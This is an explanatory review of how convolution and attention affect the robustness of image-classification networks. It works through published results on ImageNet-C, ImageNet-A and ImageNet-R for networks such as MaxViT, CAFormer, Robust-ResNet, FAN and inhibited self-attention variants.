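Alternating designs usually put some attention on large feature maps, and most, including AlterNet, limit it there to small windows to save computation. The evidence on whether small windows harm robustness looks contradictory at first, because Park and Kim favour local attention while Mao and colleagues warn against it.

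Park and Kim compared global attention with 3×3 and 5×5 neighbourhoods in a ViT on CIFAR-100, using a grid of 8×8 patches. On clean images, 5×5 did better than global attention. On CIFAR-100-C, 5×5 was clearly more robust than 3×3, but they give no result there for global attention. Mao and colleagues found that using local windows instead of global attention in DeiT-Ti raised mCE on ImageNet from 71.1 to 76.9.

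The two results on corrupted images do not conflict. The longer reach was more robust in both, but one study compared 3×3 with 5×5, and the other compared windows with the whole map. Both results are consistent with robustness simply increasing with reach. They are also consistent with 5×5 being the best size on CIFAR-100-C, where neither study tested global attention.

The real disagreement is about clean accuracy. Local attention beat global attention on CIFAR-100 but cut DeiT-Ti's accuracy on ImageNet by 3.1 points. One likely reason is the shape of the neighbourhoods. Park and Kim centre a neighbourhood on each position, so the neighbourhoods overlap and information spreads further with every layer. Mao and colleagues describe windows that do not overlap, and DeiT-Ti has no convolutions after its stem to carry information between them. The datasets also differ, and under Park and Kim's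 account of the training loss, limiting attention should help most when data is scarce.

The drop in clean accuracy can also explain the whole rise in DeiT-Ti's mCE. At 2.1 points of mCE per point of accuracy, losing 3.1 points of accuracy should raise mCE by 6.6, and it rose by 5.8. The windows made the network worse in general but not unusually sensitive to corruption. The adversarial results are also inconclusive, since accuracy fell under FGSM (22.3% to 21.0%) and rose under PGD (6.2% to 9.0%).

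These results are weak evidence about windows in AlterNet, where convolution blocks link the windows and attention in the last stage is probably global. Swin is better evidence about windows at high resolution, and its scores are poor. Swin-S and PVTv2-B3 both have attention in all four stages, similar sizes and almost equal clean accuracy (83.1% and 83.2%), but *TransNeXt* reports an mCE of 54.9 for Swin-S and 48.0 for PVTv2-B3. PVTv2 shortens the list of keys so that each position can still attend to the whole map, but it also has convolutions in its feed-forward layers. The original PVT had global reach without those convolutions and did worse than Swin at a similar size, so long reach at high resolution evidently isn't enough by itself.

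TransNeXt combines both kinds of attention. In its first three stages, each position attends to its 3×3 neighbourhood and to a pooled summary of the whole map. For a 224-pixel image the summary has 7×7 positions, so each query is compared with 58 keys instead of up to 3,136. Replacing PVTv2's attention with this version lowered mCE from 54.6 to 51.7. It also raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points, which would explain most of the drop in mCE. *TransNeXt* also reports that window size had a negligible effect on performance, and attributes this to the attention to the pooled summary. If that holds on corrupted images, small windows would be harmful mainly when a network has no other way to connect distant positions.

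### MaxViT and TransNeXt against late attention

MaxViT alternates convolution and attention within every block of all four stages. According to *MaxViT-UNet* (2023), a paper on medical images, each block applies an MBConv convolution, then attention within windows, then attention over a grid of positions spread evenly across the whole feature map. *A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (2023) notes that this lets MaxViT combine local and global information even in its early stages.

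For example, a 56×56 map divides into 64 windows of 7×7, or 49 positions each, so attention within the windows takes about 154,000 comparisons. Grid attention groups every eighth position in each direction, which also gives groups of 49 and the same number of comparisons. Together they take about 307,000 comparisons, while full global attention takes 9.8 million.

*TransNeXt* gives ImageNet-C scores for MaxViT and for its own network, which makes a rough comparison with ConvFormer and CAFormer possible. All these models trained on ImageNet alone and run at 224 pixels. The table lists them by clean accuracy:

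| Network | Attention | Parameters | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-T | every block | 31 million | 83.4% | 49.6 |
| CAFormer-S18 | last two stages | 26 million | 83.6% | 47.4 |
| MaxViT-S | every block | 69 million | 84.4% | 46.4 |
| ConvFormer-M36 | none | 57 million | 84.5% | 46.5 |
| CAFormer-S36 | last two stages | 39 million | 84.5% | 44.7 |
| TransNeXt-Small | every block | 50 million | 84.7% | 43.9 |
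| ConvFormer-B36 | none | 100 million | 84.8% | 46.3 |
| MaxViT-B | every block | 120 million | 84.9% | 43.6 |
| CAFormer-M36 | last two stages | 56 million | 85.2% | 42.6 |

In all three comparisons, CAFormer has fewer parameters than the MaxViT of similar clean accuracy and an mCE 1.0 to 2.2 points lower. CAFormer's slightly better clean accuracy explains some of the difference in mCE. MaxViT-S does no better than ConvFormer-M36, which has no attention layers, though MaxViT-B beats the largest ConvFormer by 2.7 points. TransNeXt-Small has almost exactly the mCE expected of a CAFormer with the same clean accuracy.

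Alternating throughout the network therefore shows no advantage over late attention here. The comparison is not controlled, because the networks differ in depth, block design and training recipe, and the scores come from two papers. Any of these could account for a difference of one or two points. But if spreading attention over every stage greatly improved corruption robustness, MaxViT should show some advantage over CAFormer.

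### Tests of alternation on clean images

*Next-ViT* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2022) independently tested AlterNet's rule about the ends of stages, though only on clean images. It compared eight ways of arranging convolution and Transformer blocks, with the networks adjusted to run at about the same speed. In this table, C is a stage of convolution blocks, T is a stage of Transformer blocks, and H is a stage of convolution blocks with one Transformer block at the end, as in AlterNet. Detection and segmentation scores are the standard measures for finding objects and labelling every pixel, and higher is better.

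| Layout | Clean accuracy | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C | 82.1% | 44.1 | 43.2 |
| C C C T | 82.4% | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| C C T T | 81.5% | 44.0 | 44.8 |
| C T T T | 80.6% | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| C C C H | 82.1% | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| C C H H | 82.3% | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| C H H H | 82.3% | 45.5 | 46.0 |
| H H H H | 81.7% | 44.5 | 45.3 |

The results resemble AlterNet's sweep in two respects. Filling stage 3 with Transformer blocks lowered accuracy, while a single block at the end of the stage did not. Attention in stage 1 also made the network worse. Every layout had to run at the same speed, so additional attention may have hurt partly because the rest of the network had to be smaller.

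The AlterNet-like layout (C H H H) is no better than attention in the last stage only (C C C T) for classification, but it is better for detection and segmentation. Li and colleagues explain that those two tasks use features from every stage, so they benefit when early features already contain global information, whereas a classifier uses only the last stage's output. ImageNet-C is a classification test, so by this reasoning early attention would not help there in the same way.

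Finer alternation within stage 3 helped slightly. With 11 convolution blocks followed by one Transformer block, the small network reached 82.3%. With two groups, each of four convolution blocks and one Transformer block, it reached 82.5% at the same speed. The Transformer blocks also contain a convolution after the attention, so even the T stages are not purely attention.

*MOAT* (2022) also alternates MBConv-style convolution with attention, and reports better clean accuracy than CoAtNet at three sizes:

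| Size | CoAtNet | MOAT | Extra compute in MOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 83.3% | 36% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 84.2% | 8% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 84.7% | 10% |

MOAT's lead shrinks from 1.7 to 0.6 points as the networks grow, and it is largest where MOAT uses the most extra compute. A fair test on ImageNet-C would need to compare the two families at equal clean accuracy.

A more recent design runs convolution and attention-like selection side by side. *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) replaces the 3×3 convolutions in a ResNet-50, except those that shrink the feature map, with two-branch layers. One branch is an ordinary convolution. The other selects positions by feature similarity, as attention does, but uses only the k nearest matches. Clean accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.1% with four matches and to 79.8% with 16. Both results are higher than the 78.9%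 listed for a ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters as the original ResNet-50. Like attention, the second branch could suffer when noise changes which positions look alike. Testing each branch alone and both together on ImageNet-C would show whether the convolution compensates for this.

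## Can convolution alone match the robustness credited to attention?

Convolutional networks can match DeiT-S, a small Transformer, on corrupted images without using attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang and colleagues gave ResNets several other features of Transformers, including the large patches described earlier. Error on ImageNet-C fell from about 50% to about 42%, slightly below DeiT-S's. Attention may still help a network that already has those other features.

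### What changes along with the operator

Replacing a ResNet block with a Transformer block changes much more than how information mixes between positions. A ResNet-50 block narrows its channels, applies a 3×3 convolution and widens them again. Each of its three convolutions has its own normalisation layer and activation function, a simple nonlinear function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A Transformer block mixes information across the whole feature map, widens its channels before narrowing them, and has fewer normalisation layers and only one activation function apart from the softmax. Whole networks also differ in their stems and stages.

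Bai and colleagues credited self-attention with DeiT-S's advantage over ResNet-50, citing their small hybrid as support. But that hybrid contained complete Transformer blocks, so its gains could have come from any part of them. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, which shares two authors with that study, reached the opposite conclusion.

### Building a Robust-ResNet

Wang and colleagues started with the four depthwise ResNets from their stem experiments and trained all their small networks with DeiT's recipe. They made every stage 1.5 times as wide as in ResNet-50 and adjusted the number of blocks in stage 3, which brought compute close to DeiT-S's.

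| Network | Order of layers in a block | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | narrow, ordinary convolution, widen | 78.4% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-DW | narrow, depthwise convolution, widen | 79.7% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | widen, depthwise convolution, narrow | 80.0% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | depthwise convolution, widen, narrow | 79.7% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | widen, narrow, depthwise convolution | 79.6% | 49.0% |
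| DeiT-S | attention, widen, narrow | 79.8% | 42.8% |

The new blocks close 1.1 to 3.5 points of the original 8.4-point gap. Their clean accuracy nearly matches DeiT-S's, so general accuracy can't explain the remaining five to seven points. ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW is an especially useful comparison because its block is laid out like a Transformer block, with a convolution in place of attention.

The next experiment kept only one of the three activation functions in each block. This table gives the error on ImageNet-C, in percent:

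| Network | All three | First only | Second only | Third only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 50.1 | 58.6 | 60.5 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 47.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 59.5 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 47.9 | 65.0 | 47.3 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 49.0 | 46.6 | 63.3 | 65.1 |

The best position for the activation function lowers the error by 0.6 to 2.4 points in three networks and raises it slightly in ResNet-DW. The worst positions raise it by 10 to 17 points. In the Up and Down designs, the worst positions leave no activation function between the widening and narrowing layers, so the two layers amount to a single linear map and the extra width is wasted. The position of activation functions therefore matters far more than their number.

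Wang and colleagues also removed two of the three normalisation layers, keeping the one after the first convolution. With both changes, error was 0.7 to 2.9 points lower than in the unmodified networks. One of these results is doubtful because two rows for ResNet-Inverted-DW have the same numbers as two rows for ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW. The 47.0 in the next table comes from one of those rows.

Finally, they enlarged the kernels to imitate the long range of attention. They tried sizes up to 13×13, and robustness generally improved, then levelled off. With depthwise convolution, going from 3×3 to 13×13 typically adds only 0.3 billion operations, whereas going just to 5×5 with ordinary convolutions would take ResNet-50 from 4.1 to 7.4 billion. The final networks use 11×11 kernels, except for ResNet-Inverted-DW, which uses 7×7 because larger kernels could make its training unstable.

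### Which changes matter most

The combined networks are called Robust-ResNets. Their results, and those for partial combinations, show how the changes interact. "Fewer layers" here means one activation function and one normalisation layer per block, and the numbers are again errors on ImageNet-C, in percent:

| Changes | DW | Inverted-DW | Up-Inverted-DW | Down-Inverted-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
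| none | 50.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| fewer layers | 49.3 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
| fewer layers, large kernels | 45.2 | 46.7 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| 16-pixel patches | 44.3 | 42.5 | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| 16-pixel patches, large kernels | 42.5 | 41.1 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| 16-pixel patches, fewer layers | 43.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| all three | 42.3 | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.6 |

All four Robust-ResNets have a lower error than DeiT-S's 42.8%, with clean accuracy between 79.0% and 79.9%. Wang and colleagues trained each one three times and got average errors of 41.2% to 41.9%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6. The lead over DeiT-S is small but fairly consistent. Part of it may come from tuning, since Wang and colleagues compared many kernel sizes and layer positions on the same robustness tests but did no similar search for DeiT-S.

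Large kernels contribute less than the study suggests. Three of the four networks beat DeiT-S with 16-pixel patches, fewer layers and 3×3 kernels, although Wang and colleagues call large kernels necessary for robustness. When all four use these patches and fewer layers, adding large kernels lowers the error by 0.7 and 0.6 points in two of them and raises it by 0.4 and 0.9 in the other two. Without the patches, large kernels lower the error by up to 4.1 points. They probably help less with large patches because the patches already extend a kernel's reach. A 3×3 kernel spans 48 pixels of the image on a 14×14 map, compared with 12 on a 56×56 map. A convolutional network evidently doesn't need layers that reach across the whole image to be as robust as DeiT-S.

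The patches aren't strictly necessary either. ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW reaches 42.9% without them, and Wang and colleagues list ConvNeXt-T, which has 4-pixel patches, at 41.6%. Both are also more accurate than DeiT-S on clean images, at 81.4% and 82.1%. ConvNeXt-T retains 71% of its clean accuracy, about the same as DeiT-S (72%), while the best Robust-ResNet retains 75%.

### Larger models and other tests

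Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks that need about as much compute as DeiT-B. On ImageNet-C, DeiT-B has an error of 37.9% and ResNet-200 has 42.2%. Three of the four larger Robust-ResNets have errors between 35.1% and 35.6%, and the fourth has 38.8%. This comparison is less well controlled because the Robust-ResNets were trained with ConvNeXt's recipe. Wang and colleagues say that DeiT's recipe did not significantly improve performance at this size, but they give no scores.

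Structural re-parameterisation, which trains a small kernel alongside each large one, lowered the error further in most cases. Because convolution is linear, the two kernels can be merged after training, so the technique adds no computation at test time. ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW improved the most, from 41.6% to 38.1%, and its larger version reached 34.9%. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* lists the same number as an mCE for Robust-ResNet, which strengthens the suspicion that the table mixes two metrics. Judging by DeiT-B's scores on the two scales, 34.9% corresponds to an mCE of about 45. That would put the larger network between the best ConvFormer (46.3) and the best CAFormers (42.6), instead of far ahead of both.

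Bai and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 could not learn DeiT-S's robustness through distillation. Robust-ResNets distilled from DeiT-S reached errors of 41.0% to 42.4%, lower than their teacher's. But they did about as well without a teacher, so their robustness came from their design rather than from distillation.

A convolutional network that matches a Transformer on corrupted images may not match it on difficult natural photographs. On ImageNet-A, DeiT-S reaches 19.9% accuracy, compared with 11.8% to 14.0% for the Robust-ResNets. At 320 pixels, the gap shrinks to between one and five points. Wang and colleagues suspect that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller, which would explain why resolution matters.

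These experiments show that a network can match DeiT-S's corruption robustness without attention. They don't show whether adding attention to a Robust-ResNet would make it more robust, because none of the networks combines the two. A direct test would replace the convolutions in a Robust-ResNet's last stage with attention and keep everything else the same. The comparison between ConvFormer and CAFormer is the closest to that test, but neither has a 16-pixel patchify stem, so their results don't show whether attention and large patches provide separate benefits or the same one.

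### The same recipe for both, or the best recipe for each?

To make the comparison fairer to convolution, Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with the same recipe, added squeeze-and-excitation units to the ResNet, and improved its downsampling. Clean accuracy was then almost equal, at 80.2% for the ResNet and 79.9% for ViT-S, but ViT-S was more accurate on corrupted images (58.0% against 52.1%) and had a lower mCE (56.2 against 61.6). They conclude that this advantage may come from self-attention.

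The result shows that the training recipe doesn't explain the whole gap, but not that attention explains the rest. The improved ResNet-50 has an error of 47.9% on ImageNet-C, about the same as Wang and colleagues' depthwise networks had before the changes to their stem, kernels and activation functions. Those changes brought the depthwise networks' error below that of DeiT-S, and the improved ResNet-50 has none of them.

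Zhou and colleagues also state that every Transformer they tested was more robust than the convolutional networks. Their accuracies on ImageNet-C contradict this:

| Size | ConvNeXt (convolution) | Swin (attention in windows) | DeiT (global attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| small (22 to 29 million parameters) | 59.1% | 55.4% | 58.1% |
| medium (50 million) | 61.7% | 60.4% | – |
| base (88 to 89 million) | 61.7% | 60.4% | 62.7% |

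ConvNeXt beats Swin at every size and is within about a point of DeiT at the two sizes where both have scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Swin scores lower because it computes attention within windows. Softmax divides a fixed total weight among the positions in a window, so when none of them is useful, some unimportant position still receives a large weight.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to training both kinds of network with the same recipe. Bai and colleagues cut DeiT's training to 100 epochs and removed some of its augmentation, which made it easier to compare with ResNet-50 but clearly worse than it could be. Training each network with the recipe that suits it best is more useful for choosing between them, while a shared recipe is better for isolating the effect of convolution or attention, provided it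 does not suit one network much more than the other.

Pinto and colleagues therefore compared published models with their usual recipes, nearly all pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They found no consistent winner between attention and convolution. They did not use ImageNet-C, so their results concern ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet V2 and sketches. The appendix to *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* shows how much pretraining matters on two of these tests:

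| Network and pretraining | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21K | 85.5% | 62.5% | 52.6% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-21K | 84.8% | 59.8% | 49.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, none | 83.7% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Swin-B, none | 83.1% | 47.2% | 34.4% |

Pretraining adds 11 to 17 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, while the two networks differ by less than five points under equal conditions. Even changing how test images are resized and cropped can reverse a ranking. With the standard procedure, a ResNet-50 variant called BiT-R50x1 scores 11.0% on ImageNet-A and ViT-B/16 scores 24.2%. With the procedure recommended for each model, BiT-R50x1 leads 26.9% to 23.3%.

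An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), argues that research should focus more on how pretraining, fine-tuning and architecture interact than on any intrinsic property of Transformers.

On ImageNet-C, recipe and pretraining also produce large differences without any change of operator:

| Network | Change in training | mCE |
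|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | newer recipe | 76.7 → 66.5 |
| ViT-S | DeiT's recipe | 63.5 → 57.1 |
| ViT-S, 12 blocks | pretraining on ImageNet-22K | 56.2 → 54.2 |
| FAN-L-Hybrid | pretraining on ImageNet-22K | 43.0 → 35.8 |

The ResNet-50 scores come from *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), and the others from Zhou and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also developed a training method that adjusts only a network's stem. In the first few epochs, it keeps the half of the stem filters whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the ones it kept. This lowered the mCE of the ResNet-50 with the newer recipe from 66.5 to 61.5, and ConvNeXt-Base's from 53.6 to 50.7, but reduced clean accuracy by about one point. Changing how the first filters learn can therefore improve robustness as much as replacing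 convolution with attention in the last two stages did for CAFormer.

### Does attention help a network focus on the object?

One explanation for attention's supposed advantage is that it separates objects from their backgrounds, as d'Ascoli and colleagues suggested for their converted ResNets. Pinto and colleagues tested how much networks rely on backgrounds by replacing each photograph's background with one from the same class or from a random class. Switching from a same-class to a random-class background lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 3.6 points for the ConvNeXts, 4.0 to 4.3 points for the ViTs and about 4.5 points for the Swins. A network without attention can therefore rely relatively little on the background.

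They also fine-tuned the networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. When they randomised the digit, accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than guessing. Randomising the photograph had almost no effect on most networks. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned to rely on the digit, the easier clue. Neither test uses ImageNet-C's corruptions, but both are evidence against the idea that attention alone makes a network learn more reliable features.

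### Attention between channels

Zhou and colleagues' network, FAN, provides evidence that the part of a Transformer block that doesn't mix positions also affects corruption error. FAN's channel attention reweights each channel after the feed-forward layer.

The first version applies ordinary self-attention to channels. Each channel is a map of values over all positions, and the layer compares every channel with every other. With 384 channels, this takes 147,456 comparisons. The efficient version averages all the channels into one map and compares each channel only with that average, which takes 384 comparisons. A sigmoid function turns each result into a weight between 0 and 1, and the layer multiplies the channel by that weight. Unlike softmax, the sigmoid sets each weight independently, so several channels can have high weights at once.

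| ViT-S with | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| no channel attention | 79.9% | 58.0% | 56.2 |
| self-attention between channels | 81.3% | 61.7% | 51.4 |
| squeeze-and-excitation | 81.2% | 62.0% | 50.0 |
| efficient channel attention | 82.5% | 64.6% | 47.7 |

All four versions have attention between positions, so the lower mCE must come from other changes. Squeeze-and-excitation achieves most of the improvement, although it ignores where in the image a channel's values occur. Better clean accuracy explains a good part of the drop in mCE. In the DeiT family, mCE falls by 2.1 to 2.9 points for each point of clean accuracy. At that rate, the efficient version's 2.6-point gain in accuracy would account for 5.5 to 7.5 points of the 8.5-point drop. FAN-S is also larger than the ordinary ViT-S, with 28 million parameters instead of 22 million.

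Squeeze-and-excitation may also help convolutional networks, but the evidence is inconsistent. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tables, adding it to ResNet-50 raised accuracy on corrupted images from 43.9% to 50.1%. Another of their tables lists 50.6% for a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy, apparently without squeeze-and-excitation. If 50.6% is the right baseline, the added units made no difference. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with DeiT's recipe, scored 48.8%, which is closer to 50.6% than to 43.9%.

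### Changing only the attention function

Another way to isolate the operator is to leave the rest of a Transformer alone and change how it calculates attention weights. *Your Attention Matters* compares five functions on images with added fog. These are the shares of clean accuracy that each one keeps when only the test images are corrupted:

| Attention function | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
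|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | 75.6% | 51.5% | 81.8% |
| doubly stochastic | 76.4% | 49.0% | 84.3% |
| linear | 76.3% | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| cosine | 72.0% | 51.6% | 74.5% |
| sigmoid | 71.3% | 41.7% | 72.1% |

No function beats softmax by more than 2.5 points, but some do much worse. Sigmoid attention, whose weights need not add up to one, is worse than softmax on all three datasets. This is weak evidence that averaging protects against corruption. Averaging should matter most under Gaussian noise, but the five functions performed almost equally under it in early experiments, so the researchers switched to fog. They also tuned the number of heads and other settings separately for each function, so the networks differ in more than their attention weights.

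van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, kept the training settings the same. Their method calculates the usual softmax weights and a second set from the same scores with their signs reversed, so that the worst match gets the largest weight. It subtracts a learned multiple α of the second set from the first, replaces negative results with a tiny positive number and rescales the weights to add up to one.

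With scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the reversed weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If α is 0.3, the final weights are about 0.79, 0.21 and 0. The poorest match has almost no influence, whereas ordinary softmax always leaves it some.

Over three training runs, the change raised ViT-S's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 39.4% to 40.4%, while clean accuracy stayed about the same (78.9% and 79.0%). DeiT-S's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 42.2% to 42.9%. van der Wal and colleagues also report the lowest relative mCE on ImageNet-C for both types of network. This is good evidence that the attention function itself affects corruption robustness, because the method adds no parameters and almost no computation.

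Averaging alone doesn't easily explain the improvement. With fixed weights, inhibition would raise the variance of independent noise from 0.51 to 0.67 in the three-position example, because the inhibited weights average out less of the noise. Trained networks may behave differently, since van der Wal and colleagues found that inhibition also made the underlying scores less extreme. Still, choosing the right positions may matter more than averaging over many, which would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that noise can redirect attention to the wrong tokens.

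Both studies compare one kind of attention with another, so neither shows whether convolution could provide the same robustness. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) trains convolutional networks that learn only how to mix channels and compares them with ordinary ones under identical conditions. Its robustness experiments use adversarial attacks. Running the same networks on ImageNet-C would show how much corruption robustness depends on learning to mix spatial positions.
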